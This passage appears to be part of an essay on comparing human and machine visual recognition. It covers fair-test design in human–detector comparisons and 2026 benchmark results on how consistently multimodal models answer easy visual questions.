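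People can therefore often see why a machine's label is better than a random one, but they usually can't see why the machine produced that label instead of another reasonable guess. The same probably applies to the knitwear. Most people would choose "giraffe" over "toaster" for a jumper with brown patches, which shows that the error follows a visible resemblance, but not that people and detectors recognise giraffes in the same way.

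Being forced to choose a label is also less of an excuse for detectors than for classifiers, because a detector can return nothing. But a detector still has no way to report that something looks like a zebra without being one, so a high "zebra" score on a striped coat could mean either that the coat resembles a zebra or that the detector has identified it as one.

### When the test is unequal

The third premise is that a detector's errors reflect what it has learned. Firestone examines this premise in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, using a distinction from cognitive science. Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does in a particular test. A child who knows the answer may fail a test because the instructions are confusing, and a machine may also fail for reasons largely unrelated to the ability being tested.

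According to *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, Firestone recommends limiting machines in the same ways as humans, limiting humans in the same ways as machines, and adapting the task to whoever is taking it. The paper applies this to texture. If a network relies on texture because of a bias in one dataset, it would be unfair to conclude from that that such networks in general process pictures differently from people.

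The Picasso experiment was unequal in several ways, and not all of them favoured the people:

| Condition | People | Detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier experience of art | Probably a lifetime | None |
| Correct boxes | Based on other participants' boxes | Based on participants' boxes |
| Choice of threshold | Not applicable | Best one, chosen afterwards |

The most important difference between people and the detectors is probably experience. Training on art reduced that difference and raised Fast R-CNN's scores by 7 to 16 points, so part of the original gap came from a lack of relevant training rather than a limit on what the detector could learn. But the detectors were still far from perfect. Unequal conditions also don't excuse every failure, because a car's detector has to work on the road with the training it has, even if better training might have improved it.

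In a fairer comparison, researchers would mix the portraits with Picasso's still lifes and have both participants and current detectors look for people in them. They could show some participants each painting for a fraction of a second, to limit careful reasoning, and train some detectors on art that isn't Cubist. They could then check whether participants and detectors make mistakes on the same paintings.

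### Easy questions that models don't answer consistently

Recent multimodal models recognise far more than the detectors of 2014, but they still make mistakes that few people would make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

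The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When passing a family required correct answers to every version across repeated attempts, the same models passed 85.8% of the families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. However, all five could solve every family at least some of the time.

A rough calculation shows that the errors are concentrated in certain families. Suppose a model must answer each of a family's four versions correctly four times to pass, for 16 correct answers in all. If it were right 97% of the time and its answers were independent, it would pass about 61% of the families (0.97^16). The real figure is much higher, so a model that miscounts the mugs once is likely to do so again.

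Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 31% of the wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in the picture, and 23% to miscounting objects. Of the 544 questions, 316 (58%) include pictures. If errors in visual perception occur only on those, a question with a picture produced, on average, at least 1.9 times as many wrong answers as one without. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with errors on text.

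This evidence is only indirectly relevant to recognising people. The exam sorts its questions by skill, such as counting objects or identifying colours, rather than by what the pictures show. Google keeps 432 of the questions private, so outsiders can't check how many involve people. The two examples are about mugs and a sign, and a model could get both wrong and still detect people reliably.

The exam suggests that recognition is better judged by consistency across pictures of the same person than by success on a single picture. If a model finds a woman in one photograph but misses her when she turns slightly or changes her coat, its success depended on some detail other than her being a person. Testing detectors on sets of pictures that show the same person in several outfits and poses would reveal this dependence, which an average over unrelated pictures hides.

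The choice of questions strongly affects the results. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026) argues that researchers should establish whether people can solve a question without regard to how models do. Its 2,876 picture questions, in seven categories, still revealed consistent weaknesses in the models.

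*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 85 questions, including tasks such as counting separate regions in a drawing. The best model, GPT-5.5, answered 10.6% correctly, while three people averaged 96.1%. Stronger models have come out since. With a score near 10% on one set of easy visual questions and scores above 95% on another, it is hard to summarise a model's visual ability in a single number, or to infer from either score how well it would recognise a person in a costume.
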